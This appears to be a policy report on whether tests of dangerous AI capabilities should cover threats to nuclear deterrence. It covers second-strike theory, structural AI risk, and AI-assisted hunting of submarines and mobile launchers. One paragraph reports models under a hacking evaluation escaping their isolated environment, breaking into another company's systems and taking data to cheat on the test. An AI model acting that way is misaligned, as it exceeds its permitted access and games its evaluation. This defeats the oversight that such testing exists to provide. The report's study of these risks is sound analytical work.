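# Should tests of dangerous AI capabilities cover threats to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability?

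## Nuclear deterrence and tests of dangerous AI capabilities

Nuclear deterrence prevents an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. It works only if some of the defender's weapons would survive the attack and the attacker believes they would. Advanced artificial intelligence might weaken either condition. It might help one state find another's hidden missiles, or it might convince their owner that a rival will soon be able to find them. Researchers call this a structural risk because it comes from the way AI changes the incentives and power of states, and it can arise without an AI system malfunctioning or a criminal misusing one.

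Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks and knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Specialists disagree about whether these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, should also cover threats to nuclear deterrence. The answer depends on both AI and nuclear deterrence, and few people know both fields. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI and other global risks. He said that AI specialists are not experts on deterrence and that nuclear specialists do not necessarily keep up with the newest AI.

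### Deterrence by retaliation

A state deters an adversary by convincing it that an action would fail or would bring it more harm than gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the expected harm. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote in 1958, argued that even a large force might deter nobody if a surprise attack could destroy it first. Many of his contemporaries missed this when they compared the numbers of bombers and rockets on the two sides. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter wrote. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

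In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. States protect their nuclear forces in different ways. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and has bombers as well. Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks that move around by road. Britain relies on submarines alone.

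A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Schelling calculated how many missiles such a strike would take. Suppose the defender needs 100 surviving missiles to threaten an adequate reply, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To bring the survivors down to 100, the attacker must fire about 200 missiles against a force of 200 (one at each), 800 against a force of 400 (two at each), and 2,400 against a force of 800 (three at each). In general, *k* shots at each of *N* missiles leave *N* × (1/2)^*k* survivors, so the number of attacking missiles needed grows faster than the defender's force.

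Schelling called this view greatly simplified, and it assumes the attacker knows where every missile is. But it shows how much the number of missiles an attacker needs depends on the success rate. If each shot worked nine times in ten, the attacker could cut a force of 400 to 100 with about 333 missiles instead of 800.

Schelling concluded from this that a weapon that can seek out missiles and bombers gives its owner an incentive to strike first, while one that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the other side's retaliatory force, does not. He even thought that Americans might welcome Soviet submarines they could not find, because a Soviet government sure of its ability to retaliate would have less reason to attack early.

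A secure ability to retaliate also limits what a strong state can demand of a weaker one. Winter-Levy credits Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis with the view that nuclear weapons turn a contest of power into a contest of nerves, in which the outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk of escalation. He told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most.

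### Strategic stability

Two states with nuclear weapons can still be in great danger if each would do much better by striking first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) analyses this danger. The version in Schelling's book opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

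Schelling asked whether two rational governments could fall into the same trap. In his model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. *P* is the probability that the other side attacks even though it should not, whether by mistake, through irrationality or because it secretly prefers war. The expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *hP* for a side that waits and *h*(1 − *P*) for a side that strikes, so waiting is better only while *P* is smaller than 1 − *h*.

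If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a government can therefore tolerate a suspicion of up to 50 per cent that the other side will attack. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, a suspicion just above 10 per cent makes it rational to attack. Once one side's suspicion passes its threshold, the other side knows this and attacks too. Schelling found that in this model either both sides hold back or both attack, with no gradual build-up of fear. Fear built up gradually only when he assumed that people shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation.

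In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, James Acton (2013) defines crisis stability as a condition in which neither government has, or believes it has, a reason to launch a nuclear attack first out of fear that the other is about to do so. He defines arms race stability as the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

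Acton regards these as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, or put them on alert within hours or days, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Within months it can move existing weapons, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba. He seems to have done so partly because he had learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. Over years a government can build more weapons, which a rival may read as preparation for attack and answer with a build-up of its own. Political scientists call this last problem a security dilemma, and Jervis is the classic authority on it.

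Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Diplomats often use the term more loosely, to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers or even generally peaceful relations. The dispute over AI testing concerns the narrow meaning, which still covers non-nuclear systems. Acton includes precise conventional missiles, which might destroy nuclear forces before launch, and missile defences, which might intercept surviving missiles launched in retaliation. He argues that fear of such systems can be destabilising whether or not it is technically justified.

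Critics of the concept of crisis instability object that wars have political causes and that the design of arsenals seldom decides whether one breaks out. Acton accepts the premise but replies, quoting Jervis, that arms controllers never claimed crisis instability would produce war without a political conflict. The historical evidence is also indirect. No state has ever used a nuclear weapon because it feared an imminent nuclear attack, so the case that such fear could lead to nuclear use rests on war plans, alerts and arms programmes.

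### The nuclear setting in late 2026

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, which has resisted on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller.

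Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a wider turn from cooperation to deterrence. China is expanding its nuclear forces, the United States is building up its missile defences under the name Golden Dome, and France plans a larger arsenal. The five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. In November, Ekaterina Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but she mentions no new limits on weapons.

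### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation of this kind starts from a harm and works back to the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno describes what an actor needs to cause harm as rungs on a ladder. A novice, a criminal group and a state each start with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise, materials or staff. The evaluator needs to determine which missing rungs a model can supply and which would remain missing.

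An evaluator begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI capability could lead to harm and names the actors and steps involved. For example, a person without laboratory training could use AI to make and release a dangerous virus. One obstacle is that this person does not know how to plan the laboratory work, so the relevant capability is the AI's ability to give competent laboratory guidance.

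Evaluators cannot let test subjects make a pathogen, so they next need a substitute task, such as writing a laboratory protocol for experts to judge. They score the model by comparing how well people do with and without it. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that slightly more than half succeeded with the model.

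To decide how to act on a test score, a developer needs a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Ideally, the developer sets the threshold before seeing the score. The safeguards might be filters that block certain biological requests, or a rule that only vetted laboratories may use the full model. Other companies can also provide safeguards. For example, firms that synthesise DNA can screen their customers and the sequences they order.

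The weakest step in this reasoning is often the one from the task to the harm. Musheno compares the protocol study with a trial in which 153 people did practical laboratory work, some of them with AI models from mid-2025. The trial found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a multistage procedure. The two results are compatible because writing a plan and carrying it out are different tasks, but an evaluator who had run only the protocol study could easily have overstated the danger. The trial provides little evidence about the stronger models of late 2026.

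Developers also use red-teaming, an open-ended search by testers for harmful things a model can be brought to do. A red team can follow any lead and may find something that planned tests would miss, but a search that finds nothing doesn't measure how capable the model is. An evaluation uses the same task under the same conditions each time, so a developer can compare one model with the next and with a threshold.

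A propensity test examines what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. An incident in July 2026 involved both. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment when the models escaped, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Capability evaluations cover the skill this required, while propensity tests cover the models' readiness to use it on a company outside the test. CSIS notes that a model can have a dangerous capability without a dangerous propensity, or the reverse, because an obedient model may help a malicious user do harm and a disobedient one may be too weak to do any.

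### The question and its possible answers

The question is whether developers, and the public bodies that test models alongside them, should test for dangerous capabilities that could damage nuclear deterrence and strategic stability. This is separate from whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. A would-be bomb-maker still needs enriched uranium and special facilities, which no model can supply. Threats to deterrence involve states that already have nuclear arsenals, and the harm is a change in what those states can do to one another or in what they fear.

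The question has three possible answers. Developers could test models for the risk to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability. They would write a threat model that ends in a vulnerable deterrent or a stronger incentive to strike first, design tasks to represent it, and set a threshold at which new safeguards apply. They could instead test only for capabilities that contribute to the risk, such as interpreting data from many sensors or finding flaws in secure networks, and report the scores without judging whether the model threatens stability. Or they could leave the risk out of model testing, and governments and developers would consider it when they make policy, decide who gets access to a model, or write reports on the model's risks.

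Suppose a new model is unusually good at spotting vehicles in satellite images. A developer that tests for the risk itself would have to estimate whether the model makes some country's mobile missiles vulnerable to a counterforce strike, or leads that country to believe they are. A developer that tests for contributing capabilities would measure how many vehicles the model finds and how often it is wrong, then publish the figures or pass them on. Under contextual treatment, nobody would run a special test, but officials who knew of the skill might still ask which governments would have the model and how long their rivals would lack one.

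## What makes an AI risk structural

Analysts have usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that some dangers fit neither category, giving AI's effect on nuclear deterrence as an example. They proposed that analysts also look at how AI changes the situation in which people and governments make decisions.

### Accident, misuse and structure

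Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accident risks as "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways". The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Misuse risk is the possibility that "people use AI in an unethical manner", most clearly when they mean to do harm. Taking a structural perspective means considering how AI will "both shape and be shaped by" the often competitive environments in which people develop and use it.

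Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back than the last step before a harm, where a system failed or a person did wrong. Someone who thinks only of accidents and misuse looks only at that step. They point to Europe's railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped bring about the war and widen it. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But if the account is right, the railways made a war more likely even though nobody misused them and the trains ran as their builders intended.

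This affects the choice of remedy. A government tries to prevent misuse by stopping malicious people, and accidents by making engineers more careful. Both remedies assume that changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations it would make little difference. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

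AI can change the situation of states, for example by making nuclear forces easier to find, and existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars.

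In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) turned this perspective into a classification. He defines structural risks as "dynamics that arise from the development and deployment" of advanced AI in the wider social and technical system. These dynamics include incentive structures, power inequalities and chains of events that feed back on one another.

Kilian sorts the risks by whether the social condition or the technology comes first. An "antecedent structural cause" is a social condition that leads to an AI hazard, as when competition pushes a company to release an unsafe model before testing it properly. An "antecedent AI system cause" is a technology that changes social conditions, and Kilian puts nuclear deterrence under this heading. In his "deleterious feedback loops", causation runs in both directions. For example, states that distrust each other invest in military AI, and the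 investment deepens their distrust. He sees trust, power and incentives as the forces driving all three.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer questions to ask about any technology, alongside questions about accidents and misuse. Kilian treats structural risks as a separate class, but he also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and his examples include a bioweapon designed with AI. His definition makes it hard to say which AI risks are not structural.

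Google DeepMind, where Dafoe now works, later published a narrower definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) counts a harm as structural if it comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems and "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour". Changing one system's safety controls or its alignment (how far it does what its developer intends) would not have been enough either.

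### A working test

The danger to deterrence is at least partly structural, rather than just a matter of accidents or misuse, if it would remain even with every AI system working as designed and every user obeying the law. This test builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark that AI could harm society even if no accidents happen and nobody obviously misuses it. Their standard for misuse is ethical, but this test uses a legal one because people disagree deeply about which military uses of AI are ethical. Governments also dispute what the law requires, but that question is narrower.

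The test identifies cases where AI changes the situation states are in, but misses cases where a situation affects how AI is developed or deployed. For example, a company might rush out a faulty model because it fears a competitor. The danger would disappear if the model worked, so the test classifies the case as an accident, even though competition caused it. This limitation matters less for nuclear deterrence, where the main worry is how working systems affect the balance between states.

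The EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "systemic risk", for a different idea. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of firms that build on a model and sell the results.

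The EU term "systemic risk" depends on which models a risk comes from and how far the harm could spread, while "structural" describes how the harm comes about. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, includes major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among its examples. A terrorist who used a leading model to start an epidemic would create a systemic risk, but mainly one of misuse. A specialised military system for finding missile launchers could create a structural risk but fall outside the EU term, because it is not a general-purpose model.

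A threat to deterrence from a leading general-purpose model is harder to classify. It concerns public security, but it is unclear how a shift in the balance between two nuclear states would spread along a value chain. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible yet uncertain legal category.

### AI used against another state's nuclear forces

Suppose a government lawfully uses a model to track a rival's truck-mounted missile launchers in satellite images, and the model makes no errors. Moving the missiles around no longer protects them, so in a crisis the rival has a reason to fire them before an attack can destroy them. This risk is structural because it arises even when the model works correctly and nobody breaks the law. It grows as the model improves, because the missiles would be safer if the model often mistook ordinary trucks for launchers.

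Zwetsloot and Dafoe described such a case. Better collection and processing of data might let some states track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be secure, and even a state with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate first. Any fighting that followed need not involve AI. They added that it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. The working test sorts risks by their cause and does not measure their size, so it cannot settle that question.

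The case fits the DeepMind definition less well, because the harm seems partly preventable by changing one party's behaviour. If the government stopped tracking the missiles, much of the danger might go away. But the government would be giving up an advantage that its rival might later acquire, and it would have to convince the rival that it had really stopped.

A rival might also believe that a government has a system tracking the rival's missiles when no such system exists. No AI has failed and nobody has broken the law, yet the rival may react just as if its missiles were exposed. Kilian allows for this, writing that the balance could collapse if states have "the ability (or suspected ability)" to destroy an opponent's arsenal first. Acton argued the same about conventional missiles and missile defences.

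In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a government that comes to believe its opponent would now gain more from striking first will expect a weaker suspicion to prompt it to attack. The government therefore has more reason to fear an attack, even if the opponent's real capabilities have not changed.

Whether a false belief about AI counts as a risk from AI depends on where the belief comes from. If rapid progress in AI makes the belief reasonable, AI has contributed to the danger by changing what governments have to fear. AI is incidental if the belief rests on a forged document, because a forgery about any other secret weapon would have caused the same fear. Making a model safer would not calm fears based on a false belief, but credible information about what models can and cannot do might.

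### AI inside a state's own nuclear command

Governments can also build AI into their own nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures they use to receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Kilian discusses this in the same passage as AI that threatens an opponent's arsenal, but the two need separate treatment because the remedies differ. A government can choose on its own to keep people in charge of its weapons, but it doesn't control whether its rivals keep looking for its submarines.

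*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. Such commitments do not restrict the use of AI to find another state's missiles. They may also become harder to keep. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race to develop AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which could lead governments to delegate launch decisions to AI.

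#### A model that gives escalatory advice

If a model advising a leader during a crisis recommends an attack, the kind of risk depends on why. If the developer wanted a cautious adviser but training left the model with a tendency to recommend force, the model is not working as designed, and correcting it would remove the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class this as an accident. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment if the model knowingly went against the developer's intent, and a mistake if it did not know that its advice would lead to harm. Propensity tests can look for such a tendency, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines how leading models reason in simulated nuclear crises.

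The advice could also be sound. If each side would do better by striking first, a model that correctly works out its user's best option may recommend a strike. The model is then working as designed, but the danger remains because the weapons are vulnerable. A competent human adviser might recommend the same thing.

Another danger arises if several governments rely on similar models. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, describes these systems as acting faster than the people they replace and, because their training is similar, often more alike. Two governments with similar AI advisers could therefore escalate faster than either wanted. The study also calls the systems' structural risks "mostly theoretical" so far.

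#### A state that automates retaliation

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the chance to back down, which may make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car.

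The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to find out whether automating a threat makes it more effective. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected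 a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

In September 2023 the researchers showed 800 British adults one version each, chosen at random. Compared with participants who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automated system rated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed his red line 12.3 percentage points higher, and the chance of a mistaken launch more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent). Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported crossing it.

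The wording may have exaggerated these effects, because a sentence in the automated version stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version, and repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Automation again made the threat more credible. Its effect on people's willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

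In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz gave the revised wording to 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the system was automated. Yet the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and they did not think an accident was significantly more likely with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the machine, or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to the public.

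These experiments measure answers to an imagined crisis. Participants learned that the automated system was real, whereas a government would have to convince its opponent of this. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that states have an incentive to bluff and are unlikely to share the code of such a system, in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. They call the changes in participants' attitudes meaningful but modest.

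The Estonian scenario fails the working test because Russia breaks the law by invading a neighbour. A defensive system like Dead Hand is a better case. Much of the danger from automating it further would come from false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to pass the warning on. A machine in his place might have launched. But that would be an accident, and this danger would disappear if every system worked as designed.

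If automation makes threats more believable, each state would still have a reason to give up some control over its weapons, and its leaders may then be unable to stop a launch they no longer want. Some strategists reply that a reliable system would guarantee retaliation and so discourage a first strike. The effect on stability is structural because it arises from states' incentives, but specialists dispute whether it would be harmful overall.

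AI that helps a government find its rival's missiles and command posts might also lead the rival to automate more of its nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to tempt states that fear an attack would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. They recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike capabilities, partly to reduce this temptation.

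### Objections to the category

Critics can fairly complain that the category is too vague to guide action. Kilian concedes that structural risks are hard to disentangle and may be clearer as a perspective than as a category. A note in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also says that a category of risks with especially important structural causes "would have vague boundaries". If most AI risks are structural, telling developers to test for structural risk gives them very little guidance.

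Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their safety plan because the category is so large and each risk often needs its own approach. They add that remedies often require new norms or institutions, which makes these risks much harder for a developer to address. Kilian proposes an index that would combine measures of how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces adopt it, what policies governments introduce and how dependent people become on it. But he says these measures describe general forces and do not directly quantify any specific risk. An evaluator therefore could not tell from a high score whether a new model endangers a country's missiles.

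The objection is therefore a good reason not to test for "structural risk" in general, but a weaker reason not to test for the specific danger to deterrence. Even if the boundary of structural risk stays vague, an evaluator can write a precise threat model that states which state might use which capability against which forces, how the other state might respond, and what would have to be true at each step.

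One could also argue that every structural risk consists of many separate misuses, so developers need only prevent each one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous expert who comes close to this view, describing risks from many interacting AI systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right.

The argument works for harms that consist of many wrongful acts. If thousands of criminals use AI for fraud, a developer reduces the harm each time it blocks one of them. But when a government lawfully tracks a rival's missiles, the developer has no wrongful act to block. The developer supplies a tool for analysing images, the analysts do legal work for their government, and the rival puts its missiles on alert to protect them.

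The tracking could still count as misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse as unethical use, because it endangers everyone. But calling it misuse would not make the danger easier to remove, because the government could replace an analyst who refused the work and turn to another developer if one refused to supply the model. A developer's refusal would have more effect if nobody else had a sufficiently capable model, since the government would then lack the capability until a competitor caught up.

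## How AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent

A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack only if some of its weapons survive, its leaders can order a launch, and enough missiles reach their targets. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security who was interviewed alongside Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, described how an attacker could prevent each of these. It could find and destroy the weapons, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliating missiles. AI could help with all three, and could also help indirectly by speeding up military research and making weapons cheaper.

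### How certain an attacker would have to be

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons a splendid first strike. If the opponent has 100 weapons and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
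| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that destroyed 95 per cent of its targets would almost certainly suffer retaliation, even though that would be an extraordinary military success. To have a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, it could miss only about one weapon in a thousand.

Warheads on submarines give an attacker fewer targets to destroy, because each submarine carries many. If a country has eight missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the attacker has a 66 per cent chance of destroying all eight. But Winter-Levy points out that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could be enough to ruin the attacker.

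The formula assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', which is wrong if one advance in sensing exposes many weapons at once or one countermeasure hides them all. Suppose a new detection system has a 90 per cent chance of working, and that when it works the attacker destroys each weapon with probability 0.999. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the defender has a countermeasure and each weapon has an even chance of surviving. The attacker still destroys about 95 per cent of the weapons on average, but the chance that none survives is about 81 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent in the table, because the misses are concentrated in the cases where the system fails. In those cases, about 50 weapons survive.

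A disarming strike could therefore be much more feasible than the simple formula implies. But the attacker would be staking its survival on an estimated 90 per cent chance that the system works, and it could not test that estimate realistically. Winter-Levy notes that no state can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine.

Strategists also disagree about whether the attacker needs to destroy every nuclear weapon. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that differences in the number of surviving weapons hardly matter, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. Supporters of the rival view, damage limitation, which has long been American government policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI that raised the success rate from 80 to 95 per cent would matter a great deal, because the average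 number of surviving weapons in an arsenal of 100 would fall from 20 to 5. Winter-Levy considers this a political question, because the damage a government would accept depends on its leaders and on what is at stake.

The worry about disarming strikes is older than modern AI. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the age of mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return, was coming to an end. In their model, a surprise American attack on Russian forces at a low level of alert succeeded. Govind Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the model made several optimistic assumptions and that Russia's defences were in much worse shape then than they are today. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better acoustic sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour those who hunt submarines.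 American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they repeated their 2006 warning 17 years later.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly search for submarines by sound. Passive sonar listens for the noise a submarine makes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse reveals the searcher, usually from much farther away than the searcher can detect a submarine. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

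AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources. Besides sonar, these include instruments that detect the small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and satellite radar used to look for traces of a wake on the surface. Machine learning could pick out patterns that human analysts would miss, and underwater drones might then follow whatever it found.

Better software may not be enough to find submarines, according to Stefanick (2025) in *Undersea nuclear forces*. Searching a large stretch of ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine or noise. If a system makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 10,000, its operators get 100 false alarms an hour. They can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss the faintest submarines. AI may improve this trade-off, but Stefanick doubts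 that signal processing can generally make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. He also notes that the range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking.

Submarines also move during a search and may enter water that a sensor has already covered. A sensor that could sweep the whole area in time *T* would be certain to find a stationary submarine by then. In the standard model of random search, its chance of finding a moving one by time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*), which is 63 per cent after time *T* and 95 per cent after 3*T*, but never reaches 100 per cent. More sensors shorten *T*, but an attacker would need to find every submarine and track them all until it struck.

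American submarines patrol the open Atlantic and Pacific, where they have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in waters known as bastions, where their own ships, aircraft and shore defences can threaten enemy forces hunting for them. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near a distant enemy's. Stefanick therefore expects the new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. Defenders can also jam sensors and deploy decoys, which Winter-Levy says can be as simple as a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker.

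The Cold War is a reason for some caution. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Soviet Union's submarine-launched missiles had a short range, so its submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. The US Navy installed underwater microphones there and sent aircraft and submarines to follow up detections. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said he knew where the Soviet missile submarines were. Winter-Levy thinks the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though he doubts that the United States could ever have carried out a first strike that left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. The US advantage also seems to have faded. Stefanick quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began.

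Forecasts differ widely on whether missile submarines will be able to stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, calls a threat to them "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined (quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics), only AI processing of passive sonar signals offered a real improvement, and it would be gradual. But *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns that keeping submarines hidden may become impossible. According to the article *See-through seas*, the university's expert panel concluded in 2020 that submarines would probably be detectable under most conditions by the 2050s.

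Some Chinese articles go further, claiming that an AI-assisted detection system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent, according to Asia Times. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the targets. Even if the claim were true, an attacker facing eight submarines would have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one, assuming each submarine's survival is independent of the others'.

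### Finding mobile launchers

AI can help more with finding truck-mounted missiles, which are easier to see than submarines. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other data than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have pictures to train a model on. A model that quickly sorted through the data could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search.

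The size of that area also determines how many weapons the attacker needs. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area in which a launcher might be. If the launcher can drive in any direction, the area grows with the square of its speed and the square of the time since the attacker last saw it. Halving the time between sightings cuts the area to a quarter, but the defender can undo this by driving twice as fast. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so both effects would be smaller.

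Many of the defender's other countermeasures need no advanced technology either. It can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels and move them at night or under cloud. Decoys are especially useful because they give the attacker more vehicles to follow and make it less sure which ones are real. If a country with 100 launchers builds 300 convincing decoys, an attacker that cannot tell them apart must destroy all 400 vehicles. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, although Lalwani notes that this would be provocative.

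Defenders can respond to better sensors with better decoys, and attackers can then improve their sensors again. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) finds that new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, but could also help a state deceive its enemies and keep its communications working. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that states could use AI to plan their deceptions. If he is right, even an attacker with a very capable model could not be sure that what it saw was real.

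Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker already knows to look. Tracking the launchers becomes important once they disperse. A government that feared a surprise attack would therefore have a reason to disperse its launchers early, which an opponent might take for preparations to attack.

### Disrupting command and control

An attacker might leave some weapons intact and try to stop anyone from launching them. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, radars, command posts and communications links. The network has to get a leader's order to the forces and prevent any launch that nobody ordered.

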